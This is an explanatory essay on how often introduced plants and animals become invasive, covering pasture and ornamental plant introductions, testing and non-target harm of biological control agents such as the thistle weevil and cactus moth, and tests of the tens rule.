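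Other limits could instead make Lonsdale's figures understate the weed risk. Species that arrived near 1985 had less than ten years to spread before Lonsdale published. *Unassisted invasions*, a review of Australia's most harmful environmental grasses, describes seven tropical species that arrived between the late 1920s and 1940. The last of them was not considered established until 1988. Many of the 442 species that never became useful may have grown only in trial plots, in which case their low weed rate is weak evidence of what would have happened if graziers had sown them across whole districts.

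Counting species also gives each one equal weight. The benefit wasn't limited to the four trouble-free successes, because some of the 17 useful weeds may have been worth a great deal to graziers. Meat & Livestock Australia's *Sown Pasture RD&E* calls pastures with introduced species an intrinsic part of the northern beef industry. The 60 weeds also differ in how much harm they do. Gamba grass, a pasture species from Africa, makes wildfires in northern Australia about five times as intense and turns savanna with many native plants into grassland with few. According to *New pasture plants intensify invasive species risk* (Driscoll, Catford and colleagues, 2014), it could spread over as much as 380,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Germany. Managing a fire used to cost less than A$2,000, but it can cost A$43,000 where gamba has invaded.

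### Garden shrubs and other plants with a use

Garden plants have no register of introductions like the one for pasture plants. *Predicting Invasions of Woody Plants Introduced into North America* (Reichard and Hamilton, 1997) instead lists 235 woody species that had already established outside cultivation in the United States and Canada. Importers had brought in 201 (85%) mainly for landscaping, which includes ornamental planting and erosion control, and the other 34 mainly for farming or forestry. Land managers and other informants considered 76 of the 235 to be pests.

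Like the Czech figures, the 85% describes plants that had already escaped, so it does not measure the risk that a planted foreign shrub will escape. Reichard and Hamilton searched early twentieth-century nursery and seed catalogues for plants that had not escaped. They found 114 species with no record of growing wild, but had to leave out many others because the catalogues gave only common names. An escape rate calculated from their lists of escaped and non-escaped species would therefore be much too high. Reichard and Hamilton note that most species introduced on purpose remain in cultivation.

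*Economic use of plants is key to their naturalization success* (van Kleunen, Xu and colleagues, 2020) matched a database of useful plants with lists of established plants from 861 regions around the world. Of 11,685 plants with a recorded economic use, 41.0% had established somewhere outside their native range, compared with 2.3% of all other seed plants, so the useful plants were about 18 times as likely to have established. The share that had established varies by use, and many plants have several uses.

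| Use | Plants | Established somewhere | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal fodder | 836 | 580 | 69% |
| Human food | 1,360 | 757 | 56% |
| Ornament, erosion control, soil improvement | 5,666 | 3,139 | 55% |
| Medicine | 3,104 | 1,621 | 52% |
| Materials such as timber and fibre | 2,190 | 906 | 41% |
| Genes for improving crops | 2,758 | 757 | 27% |

Among plants with only one use, fodder plants and those in the group with ornamentals had the highest shares.

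The factor of 18 comes from comparing plants that people moved around the world with plants that mostly nobody moved. A plant that never leaves its native range can't establish on another continent. A fairer comparison would be with other cultivated plants, and van Kleunen and colleagues mention about 60,000 further species that gardeners grow at least occasionally. Only about 7,200 plants outside the database of useful plants have established anywhere. Even if all of them came from gardens, at most 12% of the 60,000 have established, and at most about 17% of all cultivated plants. These percentages count any plant that established in at least one region of the world over several centuries, which is a much lower bar than spreading widely or doing harm.

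### Does choosing useful plants select for invasive ones?

Lonsdale's table seems to answer this with a clear yes. Of the useful species, 81% became weeds, compared with 10% of the rest.

Driscoll and colleagues argue that pasture plants become invasive because of their own characteristics. Breeders select them for fast growth and tolerance of harsh conditions, traits that also help a plant invade. Some breeders add fungi that live inside the plant and can protect it from disease or seed-eating animals. New varieties may also cross with nearby weeds of the same species, giving the weeds more genetic variation to adapt with.

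The garden data partly fit this argument. Reichard and Hamilton found that woody invaders were more likely than non-invaders to reproduce vegetatively (from pieces of root or stem, for example) and to have seeds that germinate without special treatment. Both traits also make a plant less work for a nursery to propagate. But hybrids bred in nurseries seldom invaded, mainly because they are usually sterile. Breeders have since tried to produce sterile plants deliberately.

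A different explanation is that people plant useful species far more widely than species they have rejected. Van Kleunen and colleagues favour this explanation for their results because the lowest share in the table belongs to plants kept as a source of genes for crop breeding, which people rarely grow in quantity. It also fits the Australian grasses, because van Klinken and colleagues found that species people had actively spread as pasture were more likely to become serious environmental weeds. But the same result would appear if people had spread those grasses because they were vigorous.

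Pearson suggests a way to tell, at least in principle, whether an introduced plant spreads because of its own traits or because people keep supplying seed. Some plants decline when the supply stops, while others keep spreading on their own, so their traits must be sufficient. Kudzu is a mixed case, since much of it disappeared when farmers stopped tending it, but some patches spread into the forest.

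The gap between 81% and 10% should also be distrusted because a plant that can't survive the northern Australian climate will be neither useful nor a weed. Suppose, for illustration, that only 100 of the 463 species could survive there. These would include all 21 useful species, the 43 weeds that had no use, and 36 others. The weed rate would still be 81% for the useful species, but it would be 43 out of 79, or 54%, for the other survivors. The useful species' rate would then be one and a half times that of the others, instead of eight times. Nobody knows how many of the species could survive there, but it was surely well below 463.

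*Has Selection for Improved Agronomic Traits Made Reed Canarygrass Invasive?* compared bred and wild plants of a fodder grass that has overrun North American wetlands. Growing them side by side can separate the effects of breeding from those of planting. The bred varieties were among the most vigorous plants on fertilised upland soil, as their breeders intended, but in wetlands they grew no better than wild European plants or the invading American ones. Breeding does not seem to have caused the invasion, though people's decision to plant this species on a large scale may have. This evidence covers only one grass, and Pearson reports that no single set of traits explains invasiveness across plants.

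So the claim is partly right. Choosing plants that thrive without care very probably raises the chance of invasion, but heavy planting and suitability to the climate could explain much of the association, and the counts can't show how much.

### Why most crops stay in the field

Food crops are the best evidence that a plant can be useful without being invasive. Farmers have selected wheat, maize and rice for usefulness for thousands of years, and grow them over vast areas far from where they originated. Spilled grain often sprouts on roadsides, yet these crops rarely overrun forests or nature reserves.

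The reason is that selection by farmers has made crops depend on people. Wild grasses drop their ripe seeds, but wheat keeps its seeds until the harvest, because early farmers could gather and resow only the grain that had not fallen. Maize can't scatter its kernels at all. Many crops have also lost the dormancy that lets wild seeds wait in the soil for a good season, and they compete poorly on ground that nobody has ploughed, fertilised or weeded. Rice supports this explanation. Some descendants of cultivated rice have regained the ability to drop their seeds and are now serious weeds in rice fields.

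Pasture grasses, erosion-control vines and many garden shrubs went through much less of this process, or none. They are close to wild plants, and people often valued them because they grew without care. Some food plants are also close to wild. Hawaiians acquired banana poka, an Andean passionflower, early in the twentieth century for its fruit and flowers, and it now covers the canopy of many native forests. Plantation trees fall in between. Foresters plant them in rows, but introduced pines still make winged seeds, as wild pines do.

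Introduced species have also brought benefits. They supplied more than 95% of New Zealand's export earnings in the mid-1990s, according to Ewel and colleagues. The tree breeder James Brewbaker, whom they quote, thought tropical countries were losing forest too fast to wait for a full assessment of every useful tree. "Weediness is of consequence perhaps in Honolulu," he said, "but not in Addis or Delhi." He had a point, since a family without firewood may reasonably accept a tree that spreads.

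The argument is weaker where the people who benefit from introducing a plant are not the people who pay to control it. Driscoll and colleagues surveyed 17 organisations in eight countries that develop or sell pasture plants. On average, 91% of the plants each one developed were on a weed list somewhere in the world, but this is as weak a test here as it was for the Australian grasses. Stronger evidence is that 13 of 35 plants they checked were recognised environmental weeds in the same country where the organisation was promoting them. Only one organisation, an Australian research centre, formally assessed the weed risk of its plants and dropped those with a very high risk, and its funding was not renewed. When a pasture plant invades a nature reserve, the public pays to control it and the seed company owes nothing. Government plant breeders are in much the same position, because a different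 department usually pays.

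## Testing biological control agents before release, 1888 to today

Unlike most developers of pasture plants, researchers who imported insects to eat weeds started checking for possible harm early on, because an insect that eats a weed might also eat a crop.

Two early successes gave biological control its reputation. The first began in 1888, when Californians released the vedalia beetle, an Australian ladybird, against cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect that was ruining their citrus groves. The entomologist Koebele had found the beetle and a parasitic fly while searching abroad for the pest's natural enemies. Hoddle, in *Classical Biological Control of Arthropods in the 21st Century*, calls the result a spectacular success and the programme the first with scientific and institutional backing. Nobody tested what else the beetle would eat, but it happens to eat little besides cottony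 cushion scale and its close relatives.

The other success was the Argentinian moth *Cactoblastis cactorum*, which Australia released against prickly pear in 1926. This time researchers studied the insect's diet first. They recorded which plants the moth used in the Americas, and they confined caterpillars with other plants to see whether hunger would make them switch. The caterpillars sometimes fed on non-cactus plants but never completed their development on them. Australia has no native cacti, so an insect that could breed only on cacti was a safe choice there. The moth quickly brought the prickly pear under control, and its success encouraged Queensland to import the cane toad.

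### How host-specificity testing works

Dodge (2005) points out in *Ecological Effects of the Biocontrol Insects, Larinus planus and Rhinocyllus conicus* that good control agents breed and spread as readily as invasive insects. A narrow diet is therefore the main thing that can make an agent safe. Before release, researchers use host-specificity tests to find out which species a candidate will attack, and they have developed these tests furthest for insects that eat weeds.

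Researchers start in the weed's native range, where they collect insects from the weed and check whether the same insects live on other plants. A hurried search can miss a host plant. In 1995 Australia released *Aconophora compressa*, a sap-sucking bug, to control the weed lantana, and the bug also attacked fiddlewood, a popular garden tree. Researchers later searched more thoroughly in Mexico and found small numbers of the bug on fiddlewood there. Had they known this earlier, they would probably have included fiddlewood in the tests before release, according to *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019), a worldwide review of attacks on non-target plants.

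No laboratory can test an insect on every plant in a country, so in 1974 the entomologist A. J. Wapshere proposed starting with plants in the weed's genus, then testing others in its family, then more distant plants, until the insect stops accepting them. Close relatives come first because specialised insects recognise their food by traits that related plants tend to share. Later experience supports the scheme, since 76% of the attacks that Hinz and colleagues list were on plants in the same family as the weed.

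Researchers run the trials in quarantine, usually in a sealed laboratory. To find out what the insect can live on, they use a no-choice trial, also called a starvation trial. They cage the insect with a single plant species and record whether adults feed and lay eggs, and whether the young grow into adults. To find out which plants the insect prefers, they use a choice trial, in which they offer the weed and one or more other plants together and count the feeding marks or eggs on each.

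No-choice trials can mislead because a starving insect may accept plants that it would never use outdoors. The gorse spider mite laid eggs on dwarf beans in the laboratory but never colonised them in the field, according to Landcare Research's *The Biological Control of Weeds Book* (2008). Choice trials can give false reassurance because an insect that emerges outdoors before its weed has set seed can't choose the weed. Researchers had run only choice trials on *Bruchidius villosus*, a beetle that eats broom seeds, and it later attacked tree lucerne, a plant they had tested and judged safe. Hinz and colleagues therefore recommend no-choice trials as the main test. They also suggest checking whether females can mature eggs on a doubtful plant, because an insect that can't is unlikely to sustain a population there.

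Officials then review the results and decide whether to permit a release. New Zealand's regulator weighs expected benefits against expected harm under a 1996 law. In the United States, a technical advisory group reviews proposals for the Department of Agriculture. A permit makes sense only for the population that researchers tested. New Zealand tested one population of the moth *Cydia succedana* but then released a mixture of moths from two sources, whose diets turned out to differ. It now requires releases to come from the tested source.

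The plants that researchers chose to test changed over the twentieth century. Until about 1960 they either ran no tests or checked that the agent would not harm crops. From 1961 to 1990 they tested more relatives of the target weed, but usually ones from the weed's homeland. They did not regularly include plants native to the country where they planned to release the agent until about 1990.

### Releases, successes and attacks on other species

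The BIOCAT database records insects released against insect pests. Up to 2010 it lists 6,158 introductions, each being one species first released in one country in a given year. About a third of them (2,007) established, and a tenth (620) gave satisfactory control. The National Research Council's *Predicting Invasions of Nonindigenous Plants and Plant Pests* (2002) also reports that about a third of insects chosen as control agents established, compared with about a tenth of introduced insects in general. Choosing a suitable species and releasing many individuals evidently helps it establish.

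Counted by pest, the results look better, because several agents may fail against a pest before one works. At least one agent gave satisfactory control of 172 of the 588 target pests (29%). Seehausen (2021) considers the 10% figure conservative, since it includes many poorly designed programmes. For weeds, estimates range from 20% of projects achieving significant control to 41% achieving some. A few successes can pay for many failures. The major American weed programmes of the twentieth century brought net benefits of more than $180 million a year, according to Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*

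Two worldwide reviews have counted how often weed agents harmed other plants.

| | Suckling and Sforza | Hinz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period of release | Up to 2012 | Up to 2008 |
| Agents released | 512 | 457 |
| Recorded attacking non-target plants | 43 (8.4%) | 60 (13.1%) |
| Judged able to reduce a non-target plant's population | 4 (0.8%) | 2 (0.4%) |

The second review found more attacks partly because it drew on unpublished reports and researchers' personal knowledge. The first review also left out cases with too little information to judge how bad they were. The share in the second review drops to 8% (122 of 1,517) when counted by release instead of by agent, because people released many harmless agents in several countries.

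Most of the attacks were minor. Hinz and colleagues classify 132 cases. In 19, insects that had run out of the weed briefly chewed unrelated plants. In 58, they also attacked related plants nearby but could not maintain a population without the weed. In 43, they could live on the other plant indefinitely, which is the kind of attack most likely to do lasting harm. The remaining 12 cases were unclear.

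The four serious cases in Suckling and Sforza's count are the cactus moth and three weevils, and all involve cacti or thistles. The lower count of two leaves out the cactus moth, whose worst effects are in a country that never released it, and a weevil whose effect Suckling and Sforza call uncertain. By either count, the recorded rate of serious harm is below 1%.

Neither rate includes most indirect effects. For instance, the gall flies that Americans released against knapweed eat no native plants, but deer mice eat the flies and became more numerous. Diet tests cannot reveal such effects.

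Counts of non-target effects are cruder for insects released against other insects. *Nontarget Effects—The Achilles' Heel of Biological Control?* (Louda, Pemberton and colleagues, 2003) cites a review by Lynch and Thomas that found reports of such effects for 92 introductions, or 1.7% of the total. For 18 of these, about 0.3% of all introductions, there was evidence of significant harm to a population.

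### Whether anyone looked

Critics of biological control argued in the 1990s that low figures like these proved little. Howarth (1991), in *Environmental impacts of classical biological control*, accepted that it had benefited farming, public health and natural ecosystems, but argued that it had also damaged the environment and caused extinctions in Hawaii. Simberloff and Stiling (1996), in *How Risky is Biological Control?*, acknowledged that few cases of harm were on record, but argued that this was not evidence of safety because hardly anyone had monitored the species that might have been harmed.

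The recorded rate of harm is roughly the true rate multiplied by the chance that someone looked for the harm and found it. In New Zealand, which probably has the most thorough surveys, eight of the 50 agents released against weeds are known to attack non-target plants, which is 16%. But researchers have systematically surveyed only 33 of the 50, and eight out of 33 is 24%. The higher figure could be too high for the other 17 agents if researchers first surveyed the ones they most suspected. No other country has published how many of its agents it has surveyed, so nobody can correct the worldwide rate of 13% in the same way.

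The gap could be far wider for insects released against insects. Lynch and Thomas estimated that as many as 11% of past introductions may have had serious non-target effects, although there is evidence of such effects for only 0.3%. The 11% is an upper estimate that depends on assumptions about places where nobody searched, but it is still a reason not to treat 0.3% as a measured risk.

Suckling and Sforza concede that most programmes did little follow-up, but they argue that people would probably notice a plant population collapsing, even if they overlooked some chewed leaves. This is plausible for a conspicuous plant in a well-studied country but less convincing for insects. In 1906 Americans began releasing *Compsilura concinnata*, a parasitic fly, against the gypsy moth. The fly attacks more than 200 species, and the government went on releasing it until 1986. People noticed that some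 of the large native silk moths declined in the 1950s, but researchers did not measure how many the fly killed until around 2000. They put out caterpillars of two of these species in Massachusetts and found that the fly killed 81% of one and 68% of the other. Habitat loss and insecticide may have contributed to the decline, and the moths have survived more than 90 years of attack.

Defenders of biological weed control also argued that researchers could have foreseen most of the attacks on native plants. In 2000 the entomologist Robert Pemberton reviewed agents released against weeds in Hawaii, the Caribbean and the continental United States, and found that almost all the native plants they attacked were close relatives of the target weeds. Strong and Pemberton (2001) concluded that the risk to native plants can be judged before a release, and is lowest when the insect has a narrow diet and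 the weed has no native relatives in its genus.

The worldwide figures partly support this reply. Hinz and colleagues class 70 of their 132 cases as predicted or predictable. In 58 of the other 62, nobody had tested the plant that the insect later attacked. In the remaining four, researchers had tested the plant and wrongly judged it safe. Hinz and colleagues divide these four by all 1,517 releases and get 0.3%, but most releases led to no recorded attack that tests could have missed. A better denominator is the number of attacks on plants that researchers had tested, which is at most 74. By that measure, the tests missed at least 5% of those attacks. This is still a good result, and none of the four did significant harm.

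The two sides were also partly discussing different releases. In some of the worst cases, people released predators, such as the rosy wolfsnail, with little or no testing. The defenders' best evidence comes from plant-eating insects, which researchers had tested for decades.

### The thistle weevil

In the 1960s, entomologists working in Europe tested *Rhinocyllus conicus*, the weevil that attacks native thistles in American nature reserves. In the wild, they found it on seven of nine species of *Carduus*, the genus that includes its main target, musk thistle, and on four of 17 species of *Cirsium*, the genus of North America's native thistles. In the laboratory, they raised larvae to adulthood on all four European thistle species they tried, two of which were *Cirsium*.

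North America has more than 90 kinds of *Cirsium* thistle. The researchers tested one, and only to see whether adult weevils would eat its leaves. The weevils did so inconsistently. The tests were a clear warning, although they had not shown that the weevil could breed on an American thistle. The researchers expected little damage because the weevil preferred musk thistle, its larvae did worse on *Cirsium*, and the native thistles were sparse. Some ranchers saw attacks on native thistles as a bonus.

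The releases began in 1968, and by 2001 the weevil was using 22 native species. Ecologists had already been studying one of them, Platte thistle, for years in the sand prairies of Nebraska, and that work provided the only baseline for measuring its later decline. They found that the weevil cut the plant's seed production by a further 86% on top of the losses to native insects, and that the plant's numbers then fell steeply.

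Evolution does not explain the weevil's damage to native thistles, because its host preferences had not changed since the original trials. Arnett and Louda (2002), in *Re-test of Rhinocyllus conicus host specificity, and the prediction of ecological risk*, repeated those trials with weevils whose ancestors had lived in North America for about 28 generations. They put two pairs of weevils in each of 32 cages with a branch of musk thistle and a branch of native Platte thistle. The weevils laid eggs on the musk thistle in 93% of the cages and on the Platte thistle in 68%. They also laid significantly more eggs on musk thistle, and their larvae grew faster on it.

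It was a mistake to infer how much the weevils would damage native thistles from their preference for musk thistle, because the damage also depends on the number of weevils. If weevils lay ten eggs on musk thistle for every one on a native thistle, a population that lays 11,000 eggs puts 1,000 of them on native thistles, and a population that lays 11 million puts a million there. Where musk thistle does not grow, as at the Nebraska sites, the preference does not protect native thistles.

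Within their limits, the trials identified the right plants, but the decision to release failed as a control. Officials gave native thistles little weight and accepted an untested argument about numbers. Suckling and Sforza, like Hinz and colleagues, say that such a release would not be acceptable today.

With a second weevil, *Larinus planus*, officials had relevant tests on native plants and still misjudged how heavily it would attack them. The weevil had reached the United States by accident, and in 1990 a Canadian researcher tested it by the standards of the time, including on five native thistles. It laid eggs on some of them, but no new adults emerged, and he judged it unlikely to form significant populations on native species. Agencies then spread it through several western states, apparently without a formal evaluation by the American advisory group. In Colorado it destroyed 75% of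 the main seed heads of an uncommon native thistle, while researchers found no sign that it had damaged its target, Canada thistle, growing nearby.

### The cactus moth in North America

In 1957 the cactus moth used in the Australian programme was released on the Caribbean island of Nevis to control native prickly pears that people regarded as weeds. The moth reduced them within three years, then spread through the Caribbean. American officials considered releasing it in the 1960s but decided against it because they worried about Mexico's prickly pear crops and the wildlife and livestock that eat the plants.

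The moth turned up in Florida in 1989 anyway. It may have flown or come in with nursery plants from the Dominican Republic. It now breeds on five of Florida's six native prickly pears. In one study it damaged up to 90% of the plants of a common species, and 15% of the monitored plants died. It also hinders efforts to restore a critically endangered cactus that habitat loss had already reduced. By 1999 it had reached Georgia, and it could spread through the cacti along the Gulf coast to the many native species of Mexico and the American south-west.

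Researchers had known since the 1920s that the moth eats almost any prickly pear, which made it safe in Australia and dangerous near Mexico. The problem was that an island government could approve the release on its own, while the United States, which had refused the same insect, had no way to keep it out.

The moth is an extreme case, but weed agents fairly often spread to countries where no one deliberately released them. Of the 457 agents in Hinz and colleagues' count, 67 reached other countries by natural spread or by accident. Fourteen of those (21%) attacked non-target plants there, compared with 13% of all agents in the countries where people had released them. The groups overlap and the numbers are small, so the difference may be due to chance. Even so, a review that covers only the releasing country's plants leaves out some of the risk.

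The damage is also uneven. Fifty years after the release, a survey of Nevis and neighbouring St Kitts found that no native prickly pear had gone extinct.

### Ladybirds for sale

The harlequin ladybird, from eastern Asia, eats aphids, many other soft-bodied insects, and the eggs and larvae of other ladybirds. Americans released it repeatedly during the twentieth century, but it began to spread only in the late 1980s. In the 1990s European companies sold it to growers as an alternative to insecticide. It soon escaped from the places where growers used it, and by 2004 it had reached Britain, which had not approved its release.

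Between 1957 and 1971, according to Louda and colleagues, people released about 150,000 seven-spot ladybirds, a species from Europe and Asia, in 12 American states and Nova Scotia, apparently without success. A population appeared in 1973, probably from an accidental arrival, and agencies collected its descendants and sent more than 500,000 to 20 states. When the Russian wheat aphid invaded in 1986, the agencies spread the ladybird further and skipped pre-release studies to save time. Ladybirds were a poor choice against this aphid because it feeds inside tightly curled leaves, where they can't easily reach it.

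By the 1990s the seven-spot was the most common ladybird in many American habitats, and some native species had declined. The only evidence that it caused the declines is their timing, because nobody had set up a study beforehand.

People tested the weevil and the moth, then misjudged the results or went beyond what the tests covered. The ladybirds were hardly checked at all. American rules rested on old laws meant to keep out farm pests, and *Biological control of invading species* (2000) calls them particularly ineffective at protecting native invertebrates. Ladybirds help farmers by eating aphids, so laws against farm pests gave officials little reason to ask how introduced ones would affect native ladybirds. Selling the insects made matters worse, since each buyer chose a new release site and no one could limit the total.

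### Whether testing made releases safer

Hinz and colleagues compare weed biocontrol agents from before 1961, when researchers tested them only on crops or not at all, with agents from after 1990, when researchers also tested them on native plants.

| | Released up to 1960 | Released 1991–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that attacked non-target plants | 18.2% | 9.9% |
| Releases that led to such attacks | 14.8% | 5.3% |
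| Agents that could live on a non-target plant indefinitely | 12% | 1% |

All three rates fell, and the rate of the most worrying kind of attack fell the most. The drop in the first row could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but the other two are statistically significant.

Some of the improvement may come from how people collected the figures. The early agents had at least 58 years to cause noticeable trouble before the review appeared, and the latest had 11. The thistle weevil took about 20 years to build up on native plants, so some recent agents may still turn out to attack non-target species. But many early attacks went undocumented, so the old rates are too low. Later programmes also often reused agents that had already proved safe elsewhere. This is a sensible way to reduce risk, but it lowers the rate per release even if laboratory tests have not improved.

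Another apparent improvement may come from a difference in what was counted. Pemberton had found that about 13% of weed agents in his three regions attacked native plants. Hinz and colleagues repeated the calculation with later releases, got 9.5% (20 of 211), and took the fall as a sign of better testing. But Louda and colleagues, who include Pemberton, describe his total as the insects that had established, while the 211 are all those released. If a third of the 211 failed to establish, the rate among the rest would be about 14%, and the improvement would disappear.

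Two parasitic wasps in New Zealand allow a more direct comparison. Researchers released *Microctonus aethiopoides* in 1982, after minimal testing, against a weevil that eats lucerne. In 1991 they released its relative *M. hyperodae* against a pasture weevil, after trials on 24 other weevil species. In the field, *M. aethiopoides* parasitised 16 of 48 weevil species and *M. hyperodae* parasitised three. In the non-target species they attacked, *M. aethiopoides* parasitised 23% of individuals on average and *M. hyperodae* 2%. In later laboratory tests, *M. hyperodae* attacked seven of 30 species and *M. aethiopoides* attacked 12 of 13, so a test in 1982 would have revealed that *M. aethiopoides* attacks many species.

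Testing works by letting people reject insects with broad diets, and it did not change either wasp's diet. "Better testing" and "safer candidates" are therefore largely the same explanation. The Australian mimosa programme, which released fewer than a third of the insects it assessed, is a typical modern example. Van Driesche and Hoddle (2016) reviewed 158 species from 1985 to 2015 in *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity* and found that agents released against insects have also become more specialised.

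Fewer releases can't by themselves explain the lower rates, because a rate already accounts for the number of releases. The number of weed agents also rose over the period. Introductions against insect pests fell in each decade after the 1970s, while the share that became established rose above half in the 1990s, which suggests that researchers were choosing agents more carefully.

There is good evidence that the tests improved. Attacks on untested plants made up 54% of cases from releases between 1961 and 1990, and 16% of cases from later releases. Values also changed. A rancher in 1968 could welcome an insect that ate native thistles, but a regulator today would probably refuse it on the same laboratory results. The records can't show how much of the improvement comes from better trials and how much from greater concern for native plants, because the two changed together.

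Greater caution may also lead officials to reject agents that would have been safe. In cage tests in South Africa, three leaf beetles proposed for use against weedy nightshades also bred on aubergines and native nightshades. Researchers pointed out that the beetles had never been pests of aubergines in their native range, and officials approved them. One of the three now does heavy damage to its weed across the country, and its only recorded attack on another plant was in one private aubergine patch. A stricter regulator would have rejected it because of the cage results, and nobody would have learned that it was safe.

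## How often introduced species become invasive: the counts since 1986

The rates for birds, pasture plants and biological control agents each cover one kind of organism and one kind of programme. Ecologists have also looked for a general rate for introduced species, and the best-known candidate is the tens rule.

### The tens rule

The rule comes from a 1986 analysis of British invasions by the ecologists Mark Williamson and K. C. Brown. Williamson and Alastair Fitter set it out in 1996 as three steps. About 10% of imported species get into the wild, by release or escape. About 10% of those establish, and about 10% of the established species become pests. At those rates, about one in 1,000 imported species would become a pest.

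Williamson used "about 10%" to mean anything from 5% to 20%. That range is modest for one step, but the rates multiply across the three steps. One imported species in 8,000 becomes a pest if the rate is 5% at every step, compared with one in 125 if it is 20%. The number of pests can therefore vary by a factor of 64 while every step stays within the rule's range.

The rule also gives pest rates of 0.1% for imported species, 1% for species that get into the wild, and 10% for established ones. The 1% figure became widely used. The National Research Council cited the rule in 2002 for the estimate that less than 1% of introduced species become damaging pests. The Cary Institute's *Undesirable Expatriates*, an article about a 2005 study, describes 1% as the probability that dominated risk assessments.

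The rule had little evidence and no theory behind it. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, write that the original analysis covered small groups of plants in Britain and Australia. Jonathan Jeschke and Petr Pyšek, in a chapter of Jeschke and Heger's *Invasion Biology* (2018), write that the 10% figure simply expressed the idea that most introduced species fail. Williamson and Fitter knew of exceptions, including insects released for biological control, which establish about three times as often as the rule predicts.

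Researchers who tested the last step also used the word "pest" in different senses. Some counted established species that spread, and others counted species that did harm, so their tests can give different results for the same list of species.

### Tests on vertebrates

In *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, Jeschke and Strayer (2005) examined all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent to find which species people had introduced to the other. People had introduced about 5% of them. About half of the introduced species established, and about half of those spread, so about a quarter of introduced species spread. The success rate was high in both directions, and European species did no better in North America than North American species did in Europe.

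One in four of the introduced vertebrates therefore became invasive, meaning that they established themselves and spread. The Cary Institute contrasts this 25% with the 1% used in risk assessments, but the 1% counts only species that become pests, while Jeschke and Strayer counted species that spread, whether or not they did harm. It is fairer to compare each step separately, and at each step the vertebrates succeeded about five times as often as the tens rule predicts. Many of the introductions were deliberate, but the records also include rats that stowed away on ships and American mink that escaped after furriers had imported them to Europe.

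*Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke, 2008) found that 79% of introduced mammals and 50% of introduced birds had established worldwide. Of the established species, 63% of the mammals and 34% of the birds had become invasive. Together, these rates imply that about 50% of introduced mammals and 17% of introduced birds became invasive. Jeschke had no worldwide data on how many animals people released, so the difference may partly reflect how people introduced them.

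Cold-blooded animals also establish more often than the rule predicts. Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues (2012), in *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders*, collected 371 introduction records for amphibians and 1,201 for reptiles, and reported average success rates of 67% and 62%. Dividing all the successes by all the records gives lower rates, 56% for amphibians (206 of 371) and 47% for reptiles (560 of 1,201). The averages probably gave extra weight to places or species with few records. *Introduction pathways and establishment rates of invasive aquatic species in Europe* (2005) reports an average of 63% for 123 aquatic species brought into six European countries.

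### All the tests together

In *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012) found 74 published tests of the tens rule. Fifty were about establishment, 17 about the last step and only seven about whether imported species get into the wild. They counted a test against the rule only if the rate exceeded 25%. Even by that lenient standard, the rule had less support than several other popular hypotheses about invasions.

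Jeschke and Pyšek extended the collection to 102 tests from 65 publications and averaged the rates across them. More than 40% of introduced species established, and more than 30% of established species spread. About a quarter of established species did significant harm, as did 16% of all introduced species. The tens rule predicts 10% and 1%, respectively. The rates differed between groups of organisms.

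| Average share of species (number of tests) | Plants | Invertebrates | Vertebrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing any one step from import to spread | 24% (21) | 23% (8) | 51% (34) |
| Established species that do harm | 18% (6) | Over 30% (4) | Over 30% (6) |
| Introduced species that do harm | 6% (8) | 15% (3) | Too few tests |

Jeschke and Pyšek propose replacing the tens rule with a 50% rule for vertebrates and a 25% rule for everything else, at each step from import to spread. They offer no replacement for the rates of harm, because few tests exist and their definitions of harm vary too much. They also concede that their new rules, like the old one, have no theory to explain them.

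Jeschke and Pyšek's 50% is the share of introduced vertebrates that pass a single step, such as becoming established. They had only two tests of how many introduced vertebrates do harm, and they left both out of the comparison. Simberloff, Bortolus and colleagues (2024) misread the figure in *Systematic and persistent bias against invasion science*, where they write that far more than 1% of introduced species do harm and give 50% as a rough estimate for vertebrates.

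Simberloff and colleagues make a stronger case when they explain why estimates of harm keep rising. Ecologists have studied more species and have learned to look for subtle effects, such as plants adding nitrogen to the soil. They also keep discovering that species thought to be native were introduced. Smooth cordgrass, which shapes whole salt marshes on the Atlantic coast of South America, turned out to be introduced along its entire length.

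### Plants, and what counts as harm

Pfadenhauer and Bradley built the largest test so far, with 9,501 established plant species and 2,924 invasive ones, where "invasive" means having negative impacts. The worldwide rate is 31% if the 9,501 include the 2,924. However, *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), from their research centre, NE CASC, gives a total of more than 12,000 species. That fits two separate groups adding up to 12,425, which makes the rate 24%.

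The average was 17% for countries and 25% for continents. One reason for the gap may be that a plant counts as invasive on a continent if it does harm anywhere there. For example, two neighbouring countries might each have 100 established plants, 17 of them harmful. If 80 of the plants are established in both countries but only four are harmful in both, the region has 120 established plants, 30 of them harmful. The rate is then 25% for the region but 17% for each country.

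The size of the region affects establishment in the same way. Jeschke and Pyšek point out that a species introduced several times to both Liechtenstein and the United States is more likely to find somewhere suitable in the United States.

The rate also varied by place, from 7.2% to 33.8% among environments with at least 2,000 recorded introduced species. It was higher on islands than on mainlands, and higher in the tropics than elsewhere, although ecologists had often assumed that species-rich tropical habitats resist invaders. NE CASC suggests a "twenties rule" for the world, but reports an average of 11.1% for the north-eastern United States and nearby Canadian provinces, which still fits the old rule.

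The 2023 IPBES assessment by Roy and colleagues gives much lower figures. It counts 37,000 established alien species of all kinds, with about 200 more each year, and 3,500 with documented negative impacts. The harmful share is therefore about 9.5%, close to the 10% that the tens rule predicts for established species. These figures were still standard in July 2026, when Jelaska and Šajna repeated them in *Editorial for the Special Issue "Plant Invasions Across Scales"*.

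The agreement may be a coincidence. Most introduced species have never been assessed for their impacts, as Simberloff and colleagues note, so the 3,500 are only those with documented harm. The number that do harm must be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

For plants alone, the two worldwide counts differ by a factor of four in the share they classify as harmful. The IPBES assessment finds harm from 1,061 plants, or 6% of those established, which implies a total of nearly 18,000. Pfadenhauer and Bradley find almost three times as many harmful plants among about 12,400. Both define "invasive" by harm, so most of the difference must come from the evidence they accepted and the lists they used. The standard of evidence can matter a lot, since most of the Australian grasses that someone had called weeds did not meet a strict test of serious harm.

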